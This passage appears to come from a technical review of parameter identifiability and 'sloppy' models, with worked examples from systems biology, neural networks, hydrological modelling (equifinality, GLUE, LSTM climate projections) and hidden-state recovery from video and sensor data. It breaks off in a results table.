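To find out how common this is, Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models of systems such as body clocks, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, they calculated how much the concentrations of all its molecules would change if the parameters moved away from their published values. They used the logarithms of the parameters, so that changes were measured as percentages.

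In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious gap between the important parameter combinations and the rest. Most combinations mixed many parameters, so a modeller could not remove the sloppy ones by deleting individual parameters. Even assuming 100 data points per parameter, 10% noise and a correct model, many parameters in most of the models had calculated uncertainties above 100%.

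Smoothness explains part of the pattern. In *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, Quinn, Abbott and colleagues review proofs that smooth models can produce only a narrow range of predictions. If a curve on the interval from −1 to 1 has a power series that converges out to a distance of 2, the largest possible coefficient halves with each power, so the tenth power can contribute only about a thousandth as much as the constant term. Adding parameters to such a model barely widens the range of curves it can produce.

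All of this assumes that the model contains the right reactions. Brown and colleagues found that a version without the PI3K loop fitted only slightly worse and made similar predictions. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that one pathway with adjusted constants may represent two parallel pathways in the real cell.

### Telling an exact tie from a near tie

The Fisher matrix doesn't always show whdifferent parameter values fit the data exactly equally well or only nearly so, because it describes only infinitesimal steps from one point. At (1.1, 1.1) the two decay rates affect the curve in the same way, so one eigenvalue is exactly zero, although no other pair of rates gives that curve. At (1.0, 1.2) both eigenvalues are positive, but (1.2, 1.0) gives exactly the same curve. Rounding adds another problem. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) points out that a numerical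 calculation cannot distinguish a zero eigenvalue from a very small positive one.

Structural identifiability tests use the equations instead, before anyone collects data. One approach is to look for parameter changes that leave every measured output the same. In the STAT model, multiplying all the concentrations by c, including the starting one, and dividing p₂, s₁ and s₂ by c leaves every equation true and both outputs unchanged. The data can determine the products p₂x₁(0), s₁x₁(0) and s₂x₁(0), but not x₁(0), p₂, s₁ and s₂ themselves, which are four of the seven unknowns. This is because the outputs are measured in arbitrary units, which contain no information about absolute concentration.

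Finding tied parameters in large models used to be slow. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, describe a method that found two groups of them in a model with 75 parameters and rewrote the model within minutes. They consider the problem of exact ties mostly solved for models of this kind, and near ties harder to deal with.

Raue and colleagues detect both kinds with the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter θᵢ at a series of values and refits all the others each time:

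PL(θᵢ) = min χ²(θ), taken over all θⱼ with j ≠ i.

The plot of PL against θᵢ shows how much worse the fit gets as θᵢ moves away from its best value and the other parameters are refitted to compensate. In an exact tie with a continuous range of solutions, the plot is flat. If the parameter is identifiable, the plot is a valley whose sides both rise above a threshold set by the noise, and the points where they cross it mark the ends of the confidence interval. In a near tie, the plot has a lowest point but levels off below the threshold on at least one side.

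For the STAT model, the plots were flat for p₂, x₁(0), s₁ and s₂, as the equations predict. The rate of entry into the nucleus, p₃, had a lower limit of about 0.07 but no upper limit. Faster entry leaves fewer pairs outside the nucleus, but the refitted model has more unpaired STAT to make up for them, so the measured total hardly changes. The Fisher matrix is normally used to calculate an interval from the curvature at the best fit. Here that interval runs from 0.07 to 1.4, which gives p₃ an upper limit that the data don't support.

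Raue and colleagues then simulated two extra measurements, the starting concentration of STAT and the share of active STAT that was in pairs after 20 minutes. Together, these two measurements removed the exact tie among all four parameters and gave p₃ an upper limit, but p₂ remained in a near tie.

The same method can test a prediction directly. Wieland and colleagues describe a version that fixes the prediction at a value z and finds the best fit among all parameter sets that produce that value. If the fit is acceptable only for a narrow range of z, the data determine the prediction, even if many parameters remain uncertain.

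### Does sloppy mean unidentifiable?

Some researchers use "sloppy" and "unidentifiable" almost interchangeably. Preston and colleagues, for example, describe the sloppy combinations in a model as practically unidentifiable. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, call this misleading because data can determine the parameters of some sloppy models. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) adds that some unidentifiable models are not sloppy.

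The objection is correct as a matter of definition, because sloppiness concerns the ratios between eigenvalues while identifiability concerns their size. A model with eigenvalues of 10¹² and 10⁶ for the logarithms of its parameters is very sloppy, but even its less certain parameter combination is known to within about 0.1%. A model with eigenvalues of 0.04 and 0.01 is hardly sloppy, yet its two combinations are uncertain by factors of about 150 and 22,000. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) likewise treats sloppiness as a ranking of sensitivities that does not by itself establish a near tie.

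In practice the two often occur together, because data are limited. If the eigenvalues differ by a factor of a million, estimating the sloppiest combination as precisely as the stiffest one takes a million times as many readings of the same kind. Readings of a different kind may constrain it much better, although researchers disagree about how far well-designed experiments can remove sloppiness.

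Both sides accept that sloppiness depends on the recorded data as well as the model. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (Kumar, Parimi and colleagues, 2026) studies a power-station generator with 11 unknown constants. After a disturbance, its rotor swings for about a second and then settles. In a recording of the first two seconds, the rotor's inertia is the most identifiable constant. In a recording from three to five seconds after the disturbance, inertia and friction are the two least identifiable, because the motion they govern has ended.

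Repeating the late recording is a poor substitute for making an early one. With the simplified noise that Kumar and colleagues use for this comparison, the eigenvalue for the direction dominated by inertia is 7.5 × 10⁻⁸. An earlier study of the same generator treated a direction as identifiable if its eigenvalue was above 10⁻². Reaching that threshold would take about 130,000 late recordings.

### Why a neural network's weights are never identifiable

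A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. No amount of input and output data can determine these weights uniquely, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, does not change the output. A layer of 100 neurons has more than 10¹⁵⁷ orderings that all produce the same output.

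There are also continuous ties. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. If we double such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same. Only the product of the incoming and outgoing scales matters, as with two amplifiers in a closed box.

Other ties appear only at certain settings. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, give the example

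f(x) = γ + δ · e^(α+βx) / (1 + e^(α+βx)).

When δ = 0, the output is γ whatever α and β are. If the input helps predict the output better than a constant guess would, a network can provably capture at least part of the relationship. By contrast, for any model in a broad class of smooth models with identifiable parameters, there is some such relationship for which the best fit is a constant. Non-identifiable weights may therefore be connected to the flexibility of networks.

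Besides these exact ties, trained networks have many sloppy directions. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) reports on a network with about 270,000 weights, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Its Fisher matrix had about ten large eigenvalues, one for each class, followed by thousands spread evenly on a logarithmic scale with no clear lower limit. This spectrum emerged during training. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the network still learned to classify every training image, but the number of medium and large eigenvalues grew instead of shrinking. The sloppiness therefore depended on what the network was learning as well as on how many weights it had.

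### Different weights, similar predictions

Separately trained networks often make similar predictions, even though so many of their weights are undetermined. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) starts from experiments that found this in networks with different designs and training methods and between 0.6 million and 50 million weights. The researchers compared the probabilities that the networks gave to each possible label at successive stages of training, not the weights.

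The possible predictions for a whole dataset fill a space with a million or more dimensions. Yet a 50-dimensional map preserved 98% of the structure in the distances between the networks' predictions, and a two-dimensional map preserved 71%. Different networks followed similar paths from uninformed predictions towards the correct labels.

A limited range of possible predictions can't explain this, since networks can fit even random labels. Mao and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to the data. In images, text and sound, a few patterns account for most of the variation, and the strength of the rest falls off roughly geometrically. They work out the consequences for linear models, where each training step multiplies the error along pattern i by

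1 − αλᵢ,

where α is the step size and λᵢ now measures how strongly the pattern varies in the training inputs. With α = 0.5, the error along a pattern of strength 1 halves at every step. Along a pattern of strength 0.001, 61% of the error remains after 1,000 steps. Models with different starting weights therefore learn the same strong patterns first and differ mostly in the weak ones.

The mathematics covers linear models and some closely related ones, and extending it to deep networks relies on the similarity of their training paths. Networks that started with unusually large weights did not stay in such a small region, so the agreement comes partly from the training method and not from the data alone.

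Mao and colleagues note that sloppy models often predict well even in new conditions, such as drug treatments unlike those in the fitting data. According to the variance formula, we should expect this only when the new prediction depends on the parameter combinations that the old data determined. A good score on more data of the old kind doesn't test whether it does.

Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Unless training includes a general penalty on large weights, the weights on that pixel keep their random starting values. Two networks can then agree on every image where that pixel is black and give different answers when it isn't.

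## Different mechanisms behind the same record: lessons from hydrology

Hydrologists, unlike many systems biologists, are often unsure which processes matter. A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Rain that falls on it can run over the surface, soak into the soil, sink into deep groundwater or return to the air. Many catchments have long records only of the weather and the river's flow, and several accounts of what happens to the water in between can fit those records.

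Suppose 1,000 mm of rain falls on a catchment in an average year and 400 mm leaves by the river. The other 600 mm may all evaporate, or 450 mm may evaporate while 150 mm seeps through the rock into the next valley. A record of annual rainfall and flow fits both accounts equally well. If felling part of the forest then cuts evaporation by a third and leaves the seepage unchanged, the river gains 200 mm a year under the first account and 150 mm under the second.

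### How hydrologists score a model

A rainfall-runoff model turns a weather record into a prediction of river flow. The simplest kind treats the catchment as a bucket:

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − E(t) − Q(t)

Here S is the stored water, P the day's rain and snow, E the water that evaporates from soil and plants, and Q the flow into the river, all as depths in millimetres over the catchment. The modeller supplies rules for E and Q, for example that a fixed fraction of the stored water drains each day. Other models have separate stores for snow, soil and groundwater, but the classical ones still typically have fewer than 20 parameters, according to *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026).

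The standard score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. Suppose a river's flow on four days is 1, 5, 3 and 3 mm. A model that predicts 4 mm at the peak and is right on the other days scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A model that predicts 2 mm on the driest day and is right on the others gets the same score. For a given record, the score depends only on the total squared error, so it doesn't show which process the model got wrong.

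### Equifinality and GLUE

Around 1980, the hydrologist Keith Beven began running a catchment model with many randomly chosen parameter sets. Beven (2018), in *How to make advances in hydrological modelling*, recalls that many of the sets gave more or less equivalent results. He came to call this equifinality, a word that geomorphologists already used for similar landforms with different histories. Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, argues that a catchment usually has many acceptable models, and that hydrologists should consider all of them when estimating the uncertainty of a prediction. The models may differ in their mechanisms as well as their parameter values.

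Equifinality is a looser idea than a near tie, in which noise hides the difference between two models. Under equifinality, one model may fit measurably better than another, but the hydrologist still can't reject the worse one because the data and all the models contain errors larger than the difference. Beven's 2018 address mentions storms in a catchment in northern England whose recorded runoff was implausibly high or low for the recorded rain. If more water appears to leave the catchment than fell on it, a model that conserves water will probably get the storm wrong even if its mechanisms are right.

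In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a procedure for working with many models at once, called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation, or GLUE. It has five steps:

1. Choose one or more model structures and a feasible range for each parameter.
2. Draw many parameter sets at random from those ranges, usually uniformly, and run the model with each.
3. Reject every set that fits the observations unacceptably badly. Beven calls the remaining sets "behavioural".
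4. Give each remaining set a weight that reflects how well it fits, and scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Predict with all the remaining sets, and report a range that contains, say, 90% of the total weight.

Freer and Beven (2001) point out in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling* that different models can dominate the range of predictions at different times. When new data arrive, the hydrologist updates the weights on the parameter sets and may reject more of them.

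We can apply this to the catchment with 1,000 mm of rain. If a fraction e of the rain evaporates and a fraction l leaks away, the annual flow is 1,000(1 − e − l) mm. We draw e from 0 to 0.8 and l from 0 to 0.4, and accept any pair that gives a flow between 360 and 440 mm, which means e + l lies between 0.56 and 0.64. If evaporation falls by a third, the river gains 1,000e/3 mm, which ranges from 53 to 213 mm across the accepted pairs. The weights barely narrow this range because they depend only on e + l. If a geologist can guarantee that no more than a tenth of the rain leaks away, the gain is between 153 and 213 mm. The answer therefore depends heavily on the ranges chosen in the first step.

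Real searches sometimes reject almost every model. Beven's manifesto cites a 1968 search by the geophysicist Frank Press for models of the Earth's interior. Press drew random parameter values for 23 depths and compared each resulting model with the Earth's mass, its moment of inertia, 97 of its vibration periods, and the travel times of seismic waves. Six of the five million models passed every test, and the standard Earth model of the time also failed. Press then dropped three of the six because their density hardly changed with depth in the deep mantle, which seemed implausible.

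In a hydrological study from 1996, every parameter set failed 10 of the 13 limits the researchers had set in advance. Another group modelling algae in a lake had to widen its limits by 50% before any version of its simplest model passed. In both cases, a search for the best fit would have returned the least bad parameter set. Beven thinks hydrologists learn more from failures to meet such limits than from successes, because a failure shows that something is wrong with the model or the data.

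### The case for finding the best model

In 1992, Qingyun Duan, Hoshin Gupta and others at the University of Arizona also found many parameter sets with good fits, but they treated this as a problem of optimisation. A weak search can stop at a parameter set that fits better than its neighbours but is not the best. They developed stronger search methods, and later developed methods for judging a model by several measures at once, which use more of the information in a record.

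Other critics, Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini, objected to GLUE's weights and called the method statistically incoherent. In Bayesian statistics, learning from one year of data and then from a second gives the same result as learning from both together. Informal weights don't guarantee this. Suppose a hydrologist uses the NSE as the weight, and a model scores 0.9 in the first year and 0.8 in the second. Multiplying the scores gives 0.72, but the NSE for the two years together is 0.85 if the flow has the same mean and varies equally in both years.

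Informal weights can also fail to sharpen as data accumulate. Take two models with mean squared errors of 1.00 and 1.02, on a river whose flow has a variance of 10. Their NSEs are 0.900 and 0.898, so they get nearly equal weights however long the record is. A statistician who assumes independent Gaussian errors of unknown size would use a likelihood proportional to

(mean squared error)^(−T/2),

where T is the number of days. After ten years this favours the first model by a factor of 1.02¹⁸²⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁵, and in practice the second model disappears from the analysis.

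Beven replies that such confidence makes sense only if the model is structurally correct and its errors behave as assumed. In real catchments, a model's errors change with the season and how wet the ground is, and calibration can make one error hide another. For example, many models predict too little flow after a long dry spell. Raising the recorded rainfall fixes this but may leave too much water in the model's soil, and lowering the rainfall in later storms then hides the excess. The best parameter set also tends to change with the years used for calibration. Beven accepts that GLUE can use a formal likelihood where the likelihood's assumptions hold, and that optimisation suits real-time forecasting, in which new flow measurements keep correcting the model.

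The critics are right that the weights are not ordinary probabilities. Beven says that GLUE's ranges are not guaranteed to contain a given proportion of future observations. But a better likelihood would not help to choose between the two accounts of the leaking catchment, because they fit the record exactly equally well. An optimiser would return only one of them. GLUE would keep both, provided the hydrologist had thought to include a leak.

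### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2006 the hydrologist James Kirchner warned that models can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Adjusting a model's parameters can compensate for an incorrect process in it, so a good match to a river's flow is weak evidence that the model's processes are the real ones.

Beven (2002), in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment*, describes how a standard equation for the movement of dissolved substances through soil gave a wrong prediction about pesticides. The equation predicted that pesticides that bind strongly to soil would stay near the surface. Soil samples seemed to confirm this, since concentrations fell rapidly with depth. But researchers gradually found pesticides in field drains, streams and deep groundwater. During rainstorms, small amounts were travelling quickly through cracks and channels in the soil.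 The equation left out this mechanism, and ordinary soil samples didn't reveal it. Scientists at Rothamsted, an English research station, had described this kind of flow in 1882.

Neural networks are even better at compensating for a mistaken process. Hydrologists now build hybrid models, in which a network supplies the parameters of a conventional model. Xia (2026) notes in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* that these hybrids fit the data almost as well when researchers deliberately damage the conventional part.

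Wang and Gupta (the same Hoshin Gupta who preferred to search for optimal models) provide evidence on a larger scale. They assembled water-conserving units in two ways, one resembling a conventional hydrological model and the other a neural network, and picked the best-performing arrangement of each kind for each of 513 catchments in the United States. The two approaches led to the same arrangement in only 34% of catchments, though they led to the same number of stores in about 75%. Units that began as a snow store and a soil store did not necessarily keep those roles after training on river flow. Wang and Gupta conclude that predictive success doesn't uniquely identify a catchment's physical stores.

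### Testing models outside the record

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) fitted two simple models to the same daily flow record in a synthetic experiment. One conserved water, while the other sent 15% of its incoming water to a sink that never appeared in its output. The first had a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.97 and the second 0.93. Both are very good fits by a widely cited guideline, which sets the threshold at 0.75.

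The right model did fit the record better than the leaky one, which had more than twice the squared error. With a real river, though, nobody would know that a score of 0.97 was achievable, and a hydrologist would normally be very pleased with 0.93.

Li and colleagues also estimate how few conditions a record can cover. They describe a catchment's condition by six variables, such as rainfall, temperature and soil moisture, and divide each into ten levels, which gives a million combinations. A 40-year daily record has 14,610 entries, so it can cover at most 1.5% of these combinations. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many combinations never occur in nature and a catchment often responds similarly to neighbouring ones. But a changing climate can bring combinations that the record lacks.

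HydroTuring is a set of 37 tests of whether hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum. About half compare runs of the same case with one thing changed. For example, if the air is 3 °C warmer and the rain is the same, less water should reach the river. Li and colleagues ran 22 process-based models, which represent stores and flows of water explicitly, and 7 AI-based ones.

| | Process-based models | AI-based models |
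|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of those that applied | 302 of 398 (76%) | 98 of 133 (74%) |

Almost half of the possible model-test pairings produced no score, mostly because the model didn't output the quantities the test needed. For example, a model that outputs only river flow can't be tested on soil moisture.

None of the models failed on the long-term water balance. They failed mainly when the researchers changed an input or checked whether the stores and flows were physically possible. One intervention withdrew 380 mm of water over ten years, as irrigation might. In 20 of the 27 models tested this way, no part of the water budget changed.

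One of the AI models was a publicly released flood-forecasting model built on a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from one time step to the next. It failed 6 of the 11 tests that applied to it. When Li and colleagues made the largest storm up to ten times as large, only 7% of the extra rain reached the river in the LSTM's predictions, compared with 56% to 100% in a reference model that conserves water exactly. After two years without rain, the LSTM still predicted a nearly constant flow of 0.3 mm a day.

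These failures are hard to interpret because the test catchment and its weather are artificial, and the researchers had to fill in some of the LSTM's usual inputs. They acknowledge that they can't always tell a violation of physics from a reaction to unfamiliar data.

Building one physical law into a network did not make it obey the others. Li and colleagues tested five versions of a network that conserves water by design, each saved at a different point in training. All five passed the water-balance tests, but each failed between two and six others. The version from the 27th pass through the training data failed two, and the version from the 2,707th failed six.

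### Why agreement between networks can mislead

When a network is trained several times with different random seeds, agreement between the trained networks can be a misleading sign that their answer is reliable, as Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) show in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*. Random seeds are numbers that determine a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training, and comparing networks trained with different seeds is a common way to estimate uncertainty.

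They used a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles. Its training data include total evapotranspiration, the water that returns from the land to the air, but not the three parts that make up the total:

ET = T + Eₛ + Eᵢ

Total evapotranspiration (ET) is the sum of T, the water that plants release through their leaves; Eₛ, the water that evaporates from soil; and Eᵢ, the rain that evaporates from vegetation. The plants' share, T/ET, matters for predicting the effects of drought and irrigation, but a model can raise T and lower Eₛ and Eᵢ without changing ET.

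Ten networks that differed only in their random seed had a spread of 0.031 in the plants' share. Gikalo and colleagues then trained ten networks to disagree. They added a penalty of about

τ · exp(−r/τ),

where r is the gap between a network's average T and that of its nearest neighbour, and τ sets how far the effect reaches. The penalty is largest when two networks agree, so reducing it pushes them apart.

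Left unchecked, this push could spoil the fit. Let g be the gradient of the fitting error, meaning the direction in weight space in which the error rises fastest, and let a be the push. Subtracting the part of a that lies along g leaves

a − (a·g / g·g) g.

This is perpendicular to g, so a small step along it leaves the fitting error almost unchanged.

The training algorithm, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can make a perpendicular push affect the fit. For example, g = (1, 1) and a = (1, −1) are perpendicular, but tripling the second component of a gives (1, −3), which is not perpendicular to g. Gikalo and colleagues therefore rescale the push first and then remove the harmful part. They also limit the push's size and keep it out of the running averages that AdamW uses to set its steps.

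| Training | Spread in plants' share | Median test error | Worst test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 0.031 | 1.919 | 2.130 |
| Trained to disagree | 0.491 | 1.876 | 2.034 |

The figures are averages over three repetitions. The second group had almost 16 times the spread and fitted the test data slightly better. The scale runs from 0 (plants contribute nothing) to 1 (plants contribute everything). An older method that removes the harmful part before the rescaling produced an even larger spread, 0.621, but its worst networks fitted no better than the worst of the seed-only group.

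Changing only the random seed understates the range of splits that fit the record. The networks share a design, a training method and a set of physical equations, which lead them to similar splits by default, and nothing in the fitting error favours a different split. Tikhonov regularisation likewise returns the same answer on every run, even when other answers fit equally well.

Even 0.491 is a lower bound on the disagreement that the data allow, because the penalty acts only between nearest neighbours. The experiment covers one model and one unmeasured quantity, and other evidence might rule out some of the splits. But it shows that ten networks can give very similar estimates of a quantity that their training data hardly constrain.

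### Equal accuracy, different responses to warming

For most of the past decade, LSTMs trained on hundreds of catchments predicted river flow considerably better than process-based models, which suggested that those models were missing something. In November 2026 Xia closed most of that gap with CaRT⁺, a process-based model with 35 parameters per catchment. AI agents helped refine it. The table shows the median NSE in years that Xia did not use for fitting.

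| Region | Catchments | CaRT⁺ | Two LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 602 | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| United States | 593 | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| Australia | 505 | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

Xia had not used the Australian catchments while developing the model. In Britain and the United States, groups of three LSTMs remained slightly ahead of a comparable group of CaRT⁺ models, by 0.003 to 0.012.

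Xia takes the result as evidence that general laws govern the form of catchment models. The result does show that a model can represent the water's path explicitly without losing accuracy. But if Kirchner is right, the score alone can't show that the model represents that path correctly. Two very different kinds of model now fit the same rivers about equally well, so a hydrologist choosing between them for a warmer climate needs a reason other than fit.

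Models with good historical scores can respond very differently to warming. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) found that their LSTM predicted past flows in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes substantially better than three process-based models. They then raised every temperature by 4 °C and left the rain and snow unchanged.

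Warming increases potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. Wi and Steinschneider calculated it with two formulas, one based on temperature and one that accounts for the energy reaching the surface. The temperature formula is known to exaggerate the effect of warming. The process-based models predicted that river flow would fall by a median of 17% to 25% with the temperature formula and 6% to 9% with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a fall of 20% even with the energy formula.

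Wi and Steinschneider attribute this to a correlation in the record. Warm seasons are also sunny, so a model can predict past water losses from temperature even though the sun's energy causes much of the drying. Raising the temperature alone breaks the correlation. A second LSTM, trained on 531 catchments across the United States, had the same problem and lost 25%. A version of the Great Lakes network with built-in rules that conserve water and tie water losses to potential evapotranspiration responded much more like the process-based models.

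Other learned models have erred in different directions. *HydroTuring*'s flood-forecasting LSTM did predict less flow in warmer air, but in the example Li and colleagues report, the reduction was less than half that of the exact reference model. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* (2026) examined LSTMs in 672 North American catchments where they predicted flow well. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the predicted flow, even without rain. Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, writes that it remains unclear exactly how LSTMs fit the data so well.

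Combining process-based and data-driven models may work better than using either alone. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) report that hybrids outperformed both process-based and purely data-driven models at this task. Hydrologists can also narrow the range of possible mechanisms by using tracers and isotopes, or by training models on many different catchments.

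Process-based models are themselves an imperfect standard for judging projections, since nobody has measured these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer. A flawed model's errors don't always cancel when its present is subtracted from its future, although modellers sometimes argue that they do and that the model can therefore still predict change. Beven considers this argument extremely tenuous for systems in which effects don't simply add up. Even in the simple catchment with 1,000 mm of rain, a 10% rise in evaporation reduces the river's flow by 60 mm a year if no water leaks away, but by only 45 mm if 150 mm does. Subtracting the present flow doesn't remove this difference, because that flow is 400 mm in both accounts.

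## Recovering hidden state from video and sensor records

Hydrologists know which quantities a river gauge misses, such as soil moisture and groundwater. A neural network that learns from video starts without this kind of knowledge, because its training data contain only pixels and don't identify the quantities that matter, such as a robot arm's joint angles.

Let x be an observation, such as a video frame, and z the state behind it, such as the joint angles. Then

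x = g(z),

where g covers everything that turns the state into the observation, including the lighting, the lens and the position of the camera. Unlike a radiologist, the learner knows neither g nor z, which creates ties even if g discards nothing. Take any reversible change of coordinates h. A world with the state h(z), and a camera that first undoes h and then applies g, produces exactly the same frames as the real one.

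### Why unordered frames cannot fix the state

Nonlinear independent component analysis narrows the choice by assuming that the hidden variables are independent, but this is not enough to identify them. If two hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian.

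Klindt and colleagues give a stranger example, a map that rotates each point around the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin. The point (0.5, 0) makes a quarter turn to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) makes a half turn to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) makes a full turn and ends where it started. Each circle around the origin rotates onto itself, so the cloud of points keeps its shape, but a straight line out from the origin becomes a spiral.

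Other distributions have the same ambiguity, because we can stretch each variable into a Gaussian, apply the twist and undo the stretching. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the general problem has infinitely many solutions. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result about disentanglement, the attempt to make each learned variable match one real factor. They showed that for any set of independent hidden variables, infinitely many maps mix every variable with every other and leave their joint distribution unchanged.

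The true and twisted models give the same probability to every frame, so for recognising or generating frames they differ only in how they label the hidden states. The difference matters to a planner that treats straight lines in the learned coordinates as sensible paths. Suppose the true state should move from (0.5, 0) to (2, 0). These points are (0, 0.5) and (2, 0) in twisted coordinates, and their midpoint is (1, 0.25). That midpoint corresponds to a true state of about (−1.02, −0.15), which is on the opposite side of the origin from both the start and the goal.

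### What time and changing conditions add

Video frames come in an order, which can break some of these ties. Suppose the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂. Rotating the axes by 45° gives

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Within one frame, w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated. But the covariance between w₁ in one frame and w₂ in the next is (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2, whereas for z₁ and z₂ it is zero. A learner that assumes the variables are also independent of each other across frames can reject the rotated pair. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance between w₁ and the next frame's w₂ would be zero and the rotation would remain possible.

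Changing conditions can also distinguish z₁ and z₂ from w₁ and w₂. If z₁ and z₂ both have a variance of 1 by day, but z₁ has a variance of 4 at night, then w₁ and w₂ are uncorrelated by day and have a covariance of 1.5 at night. This method requires knowing which condition each frame comes from and assuming that g is the same in both. Researchers call this extra information an auxiliary variable, which can be the time of day, a class label or the recording environment.

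These examples rule out only rotations. Ruling out every possible warp takes more variation and further assumptions. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods researchers have used, including restricting g, intervening on the hidden variables and using several views of the same scene. When such a method fully succeeds, typically only the order, sign or scale of the variables remains ambiguous, and these are matters of labelling.

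### Rebuilding a state from one sensor

A sensor may also record only part of the state. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and its speed, and one reading of the angle doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging. Two readings in quick succession do. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a general version of this. If the state has m dimensions and a sensor takes a reading y at regular intervals τ, the list of 2m + 1 readings

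(y(t), y(t − τ), …, y(t − 2mτ))

almost always matches the state one-to-one, through a smooth change of coordinates. Seven successive readings of a single variable are therefore enough for a system with a three-dimensional state. Because the list fixes the state, it also fixes the next reading.

The theorem requires the state to follow a smooth, reversible and deterministic rule within a bounded region, and the readings to be smooth, noise-free functions of the state. Even then it holds only "almost always", and some of the exceptions occur in practice. For example, if the sensor records only the pendulum's height, a swing and its mirror image produce the same heights forever, so no number of readings can distinguish them. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the height, but it does for predicting whether the pendulum will hit a cup on its left.

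In other cases, noise makes different hidden states fit the record almost equally well. If a pendulum swings 0.2 radians to each side with a period of two seconds, its top speed is about 0.63 radians per second. With errors of 0.01 radians in each angle, two readings a hundredth of a second apart give the speed with an error of about 1.4 radians per second, more than twice the top speed. Taking the readings a tenth of a second apart reduces the error to 0.14 radians per second.

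Even with perfect readings, a long record covers only the states the system visited. The original theorem also assumes that nothing outside the system influences it, so it doesn't apply to a robot that someone is steering.

### When LeJEPA recovers the state

LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues study, gives related frames similar lists of numbers and keeps the lists as a whole Gaussian. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

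- The N hidden variables are independent and standard Gaussian.
- Each one changes between related frames by z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for all of them.
- The network outputs N numbers, and their distribution is exactly standard Gaussian.

Let h(z) be the network's output for the frame that the state z produces. The theorem states that

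E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N,

with equality if and only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A network can reach this minimum only if the frames contain the whole state.

The proof relies on the outputs having a fixed variance, so making related outputs close is the same as making them highly correlated. Any output is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts built from Hermite polynomials. Between related frames, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a purely linear output has a correlation of 0.9, while one whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has 0.855. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the training score worse. A rotation leaves the score unchanged, because all the variables have the same ρ.

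Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse result that, among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery.

Real training stops slightly short of the minimum. If the final loss is δ above the minimum and the outputs have the right covariance, the average squared error in the recovered state is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.06 for ρ = 0.9 but 0.76 for ρ = 0.99, compared with a variance of 1 for each hidden variable. So when related frames are nearly identical, models that score almost equally well can represent the state quite differently.

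### The same arm, two kinds of data

Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder and a wrist. They trained networks on pairs of images from two sources. The first was pairs of poses drawn from the Gaussian process in the theorem. These resemble thorough random exploration, though no controller moved the arm to produce them. The second was poses from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller steered the arm towards targets.

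They then measured how well a linear formula could recover the joint angles from each network's output. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a negative score means the formula did worse than always guessing the average.

| Training pairs | Shoulder | Wrist |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian poses, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 (both joints together) | |
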